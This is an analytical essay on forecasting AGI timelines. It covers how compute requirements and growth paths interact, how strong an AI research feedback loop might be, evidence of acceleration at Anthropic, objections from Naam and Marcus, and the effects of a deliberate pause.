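Two forecasters who have separated the compute requirement from the path of compute growth can find the source of their disagreement by swapping inputs. Suppose Anna has a median gap of 4 OOM and expects compute to keep growing by 1 OOM a year, while Ben has a median gap of 6 OOM and expects the slowdown on the worked path. Both have a standard deviation of 2 OOM. Anna's median year is 2031 and Ben's is 2041.

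| Requirement | Compute path | Median | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Anna's | 2031 | 50% | over 99% |
| Anna's | Ben's | 2031 | 50% | 84% |
| Ben's | Anna's | 2033 | 16% | over 99% |
| Ben's | Ben's | 2041 | 16% | 50% |

If Anna adopts Ben's growth path, her median doesn't move, because compute reaches 4 OOM just as the slowdown begins. She might conclude that they disagree only about the requirement. But if Ben adopts Anna's path, his median moves eight years earlier, so he might conclude that they disagree mostly about growth. The path accounts for none of the ten-year gap between their medians in the first case and eight years of it in the second. The requirement accounts for the rest.

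They should therefore calculate all four combinations of the two inputs. Their ten-year disagreement comes mostly from the inputs acting together, because Ben's higher requirement exposes his forecast to the slowdown. Their paths are identical before 2031, so the 34-point difference in their chances by then comes entirely from the requirement. For 2041, switching either input alone to Anna's raises Ben's chance substantially.

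Kokotajlo's December figures show the same kind of interaction. Assuming that doublings don't get easier moved his estimate for the Automated Coder from about 2029 to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months then brought it back to 2030, four years earlier. The shorter doubling time could not have removed four years under his original assumption, since that would have put the milestone in 2025.

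The AI Futures Project also used this approach to explain why its new model gives a later date than its old one for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. With median inputs, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributed about two of those five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone. Revised parameters, slower growth in compute and labour, and the inclusion of compute for experiments each added about one year. These shares might change if the swaps were made in a different order, so the exact split matters less than the finding that slower input growth explains only a small part of the delay.

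Part of a disagreement may come from outside the model. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about two and a half years later than Kokotajlo's, but their models' medians were only about a year apart. Kokotajlo kept his model's median, while Lifland added a year and a half to his for errors and data shortages. Agreeing on every parameter would therefore have left more than half of the gap in place.

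## Does the conversion hold if AI speeds up its own development?

Every date so far came from a compute path that the forecaster fixed in advance. Limits on money, chips or power could slow growth along that path, but the path was the same whether AGI was one OOM away or ten. That assumption fails if AI affects how fast its own inputs grow.

The formula F_R(c(t)) still works for some kinds of feedback. If growth speeds up once effective compute passes a certain level, the forecaster can work out the new compute path and use it for every requirement. But if growth depends on how much of the gap between current and required compute remains, each possible requirement has its own path, so the forecaster has to calculate each date separately. Each percentile of the requirement still converts to the same percentile of the date, as long as a higher requirement always means a later date.

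### Three ways AI progress changes the path

Better AI earns revenue, which pays for more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models this as a loop from AI capabilities to income to investment and back. The loop can run through the whole economy or a single company, and the paper treats it as self-evident that the loop already operates within companies. While money is the main limit on compute, the loop shortens the years per OOM, after a delay for construction. Once chip factories are the limit, extra revenue mostly raises prices until someone builds more factories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become more than ten times as expensive. If prices rose tenfold, a developer with ten times the budget could buy no more compute than before.

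AI that does research speeds up algorithmic progress, which shortens the years per OOM without new chips. This can start well before AGI, but diminishing returns limit it. In the standard model of innovation that Cunningham and colleagues start from, a one-time doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find. They estimate that efficiency has grown roughly in proportion to research effort, so the doubling eventually makes algorithms twice as efficient as they would have been. That gain of 0.3 OOM saves less than four months at 1 OOM a year and 18 months at 0.2 OOM a year. Growth stays faster only if AI's contribution keeps increasing.

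The third effect increases the number of years per OOM. When compute grows more slowly, developers can run fewer experiments than they otherwise would, and algorithmic progress slows within months, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Experiments use most of the compute for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 90% at OpenAI in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs. A shortage of chips would also hold back AIs doing research, because they too need to test their ideas. Nobody knows how far extra research labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to estimate this, but it was inconclusive.

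Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up with them, so AI researchers couldn't make up for a slowdown. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because training runs were growing. If compute were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

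### How the AI Futures Model combines these effects

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, includes the second and third effects but not the revenue loop. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model projects that growth in compute and human labour will slow over time. Compute, human labour and AI coders together determine how fast software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the AI coders more useful.

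Automating coding helps less and less, because a company that can write any experiment instantly still has to wait for chips to run it. After the Automated Coder, progress therefore depends more on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With median inputs, better taste alone doesn't keep progress accelerating, since each doubling of how much AI speeds up research would take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations each doubling takes less time than the one before.

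The new model's forecast for the superhuman coder is five years later than the old model's. Slower growth in compute and labour explains only about one of those years, and a smaller effect of AI on research explains about two. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. It also gave larger speed-ups to AI systems partway to the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

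### Fast growth for the last OOM

AI that speeds up its own development can shorten a slowdown. On the earlier worked path, growth falls from 1 OOM a year to 0.2 at the start of 2031, when a gap that was 6 OOM at the start of 2027 still has 2 OOM left. Without feedback, those 2 OOM take ten years, and the gap closes in 2041. Suppose instead that AI within 1 OOM of the requirement is good enough at research to bring growth back to 1 OOM a year. The first remaining OOM still takes five years, but the second takes only one, so the gap closes in 2037.

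The table applies this to the earlier requirement distribution, which has a mean gap of 6 OOM and a standard deviation of 2 OOM. It also shows the case where fast growth returns at a fixed level, 5 OOM above the level at the start of 2027, regardless of how much compute AGI requires.

| | No feedback | Feedback within 1 OOM of the requirement | Feedback after 5 OOM of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | mid-2030 | mid-2030 | mid-2030 |
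| Median | 2041 | 2037 | 2037 |
| 90th percentile | late 2053 | late 2049 | mid-2039 |
| Chance by the start of 2035 | 27% | 42% | 27% |

When feedback depends on the remaining gap, every gap of 5 OOM or more closes four years earlier. This shifts the late tail earlier but doesn't shorten it. The 90th percentile is still almost 13 years after the median, and each extra OOM in the requirement still adds five years. The dates are the same as if the slowdown had started a year later.

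Feedback at a fixed level gives the same median but removes most of the tail. Once growth has recovered, each additional order of magnitude of required compute adds only one year, even when the requirement is very high.

The amount of compute AI needs before it is much use in research can be treated as rising with the amount AGI needs or as independent of it, and either choice is defensible. Someone who thinks AGI needs an enormous amount of compute may also think that AI needs a lot of it to be useful in research. But if today's models already speed up research, they do so however much compute AGI turns out to require.

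If AI starts speeding up its own development only when it reaches a milestone, the speedup can't make that milestone arrive sooner. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that automated AI research could add 5 or more OOM of effective compute in a year, compared with about 0.5 OOM a year from algorithmic progress in 2024. That would mainly shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence. It would make AGI arrive sooner only if AI could do AI research much earlier than it could do most other work.

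### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the research loop could keep accelerating progress with no growth in human labour or compute. The answer depends on how much more research a better model makes possible, how much that research improves algorithms, and how much the new algorithms improve the next model. The strength of the loop is the product of these three effects, and it has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

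They find that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their calibration, each OOM of effective compute has to make research ten times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about 1.1 OOM by their estimates, so research productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. On a log scale, a fourfold gain is about 0.56 of a twelvefold gain, so the loop's strength is at most about 0.56.

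A feedback loop with a strength s below 1 still speeds up progress. If the other inputs add 1 OOM of effective compute, the resulting better models add another s OOM, those add s² OOM, and so on. If s stays constant, the total is 1 / (1 − s) OOM. A strength of 0.56 would eventually make effective compute grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 only multiplies the growth that other inputs provide, so progress still slows when those inputs grow more slowly. If they provide 0.2 OOM a year after 2031, a loop strength of 0.5 doubles that to 0.4, and each OOM takes two and a half years instead of five.

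In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, call this calibration very loose and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper suggests that the speedup from better models has been getting stronger.

AI companies' own measures also suggest a speedup but are hard to convert into OOM per year. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, and giving agents a much larger share of compute shows only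 that OpenAI expects them to be useful.

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is a more direct measure of progress. If scores rise in proportion to OOMs of effective compute, and effective compute had been growing 12x a year, it now grows by about 2 OOMs a year at Anthropic. One OOM then takes six months instead of eleven. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, in which case one OOM could take between four and nine months.

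METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Even so, a near doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since a loop with a constant strength of just under 0.5 would eventually produce the same speedup.

Other reasons for caution, reported by Infobae, are that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive.

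The result still surprised many forecasters. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after the report, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

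### Naam's criticism

Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength the way Cunningham and colleagues do, the loop's current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up progress by 11% to 25%. Both figures are below METR's range, which starts at 30%.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, its models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% time horizon was roughly 15 minutes in July. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave about four hours for the same period, 16 times as long. Naam also notes that in Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

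These figures are good evidence that AI couldn't yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence of how much it speeds up human researchers. METR found that research at Anthropic advances mainly through AI assistance, so a model that needs frequent correction can still reduce the number of years per order of magnitude.

Naam's argument from diminishing returns is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while paying people continued to bring gains. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

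Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, which METR's findings now contradict, at least for Anthropic's unreleased models.

Each trip around the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't grow towards infinity in a finite time unless these trips quickly become almost instantaneous. As long as every new model needs weeks or months of training, capabilities can grow very fast but will remain finite at any given date.

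### What if the missing ingredient is an idea?

Another objection is that compute may not be the bottleneck for AGI. Gary Marcus responded to Anthropic's claims about self-improvement in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He argued that the company had shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will require new ideas. Yann LeCun, who co-founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, considers language models a dead end and works instead on "world models", which learn to predict how the world behaves.

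Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection to Cotra's forecast in 2021. He argued that AGI would probably come from a different kind of method, and that nobody can work out in advance how much compute an uninvented method needs. His objection doesn't necessarily favour late dates, because a new method could need much less compute than forecasters expect.

If AGI needs both enough compute and a new idea, and the two arrive independently, then

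P(arrival by t) = F_R(c(t)) × P(idea by t).

The table uses the same requirement distribution and starts the search for the idea in 2027, with a constant chance of success over time.

| | Median if compute keeps growing 1 OOM a year | Median with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No new idea needed | 2033 | 2041 |
| Idea takes 20 years on average | late 2040 | early 2048 |
| Idea takes 10 years on average | mid-2035 | late 2043 |

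If compute keeps growing quickly and the idea takes 20 years on average, the median depends almost entirely on how long the idea takes, so adding an order of magnitude to the compute requirement would hardly change the median.

The usual reply is that compute also speeds up the search for ideas, because researchers can run more experiments and AI can do some of the research. Kokotajlo thinks current methods may lack the ability to keep learning on the job and to learn from as little data as people do. He expects such gaps to close soon after AI research speeds up. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where persistence uncovers many easy results.

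In the table, doubling the speed of the search brings the median forward by more than five years if compute keeps growing quickly, and by more than four with the slowdown. So the reply matters if the search speeds up that much, but it may not, since some ideas have to wait for earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might speed up progress on easily checked tasks, including much of AI research, without improving as quickly at the rest. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore stronger evidence about when AI will automate coding than about when it will be able to do almost all cognitive work.

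### A deliberate pause

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

How long a pause delays AGI depends on what stops. If developers pause large training runs but keep building data centres and improving algorithms, they can return to the old path afterwards, and only milestones that would have arrived during the pause are late. If effective compute stops growing for one year before 2031, and the limits on chips still arrive on schedule, the worked path loses one of its four years of fast growth. With a gap of 6 OOM, that one-year pause delays AGI by five years, from 2041 to 2046.
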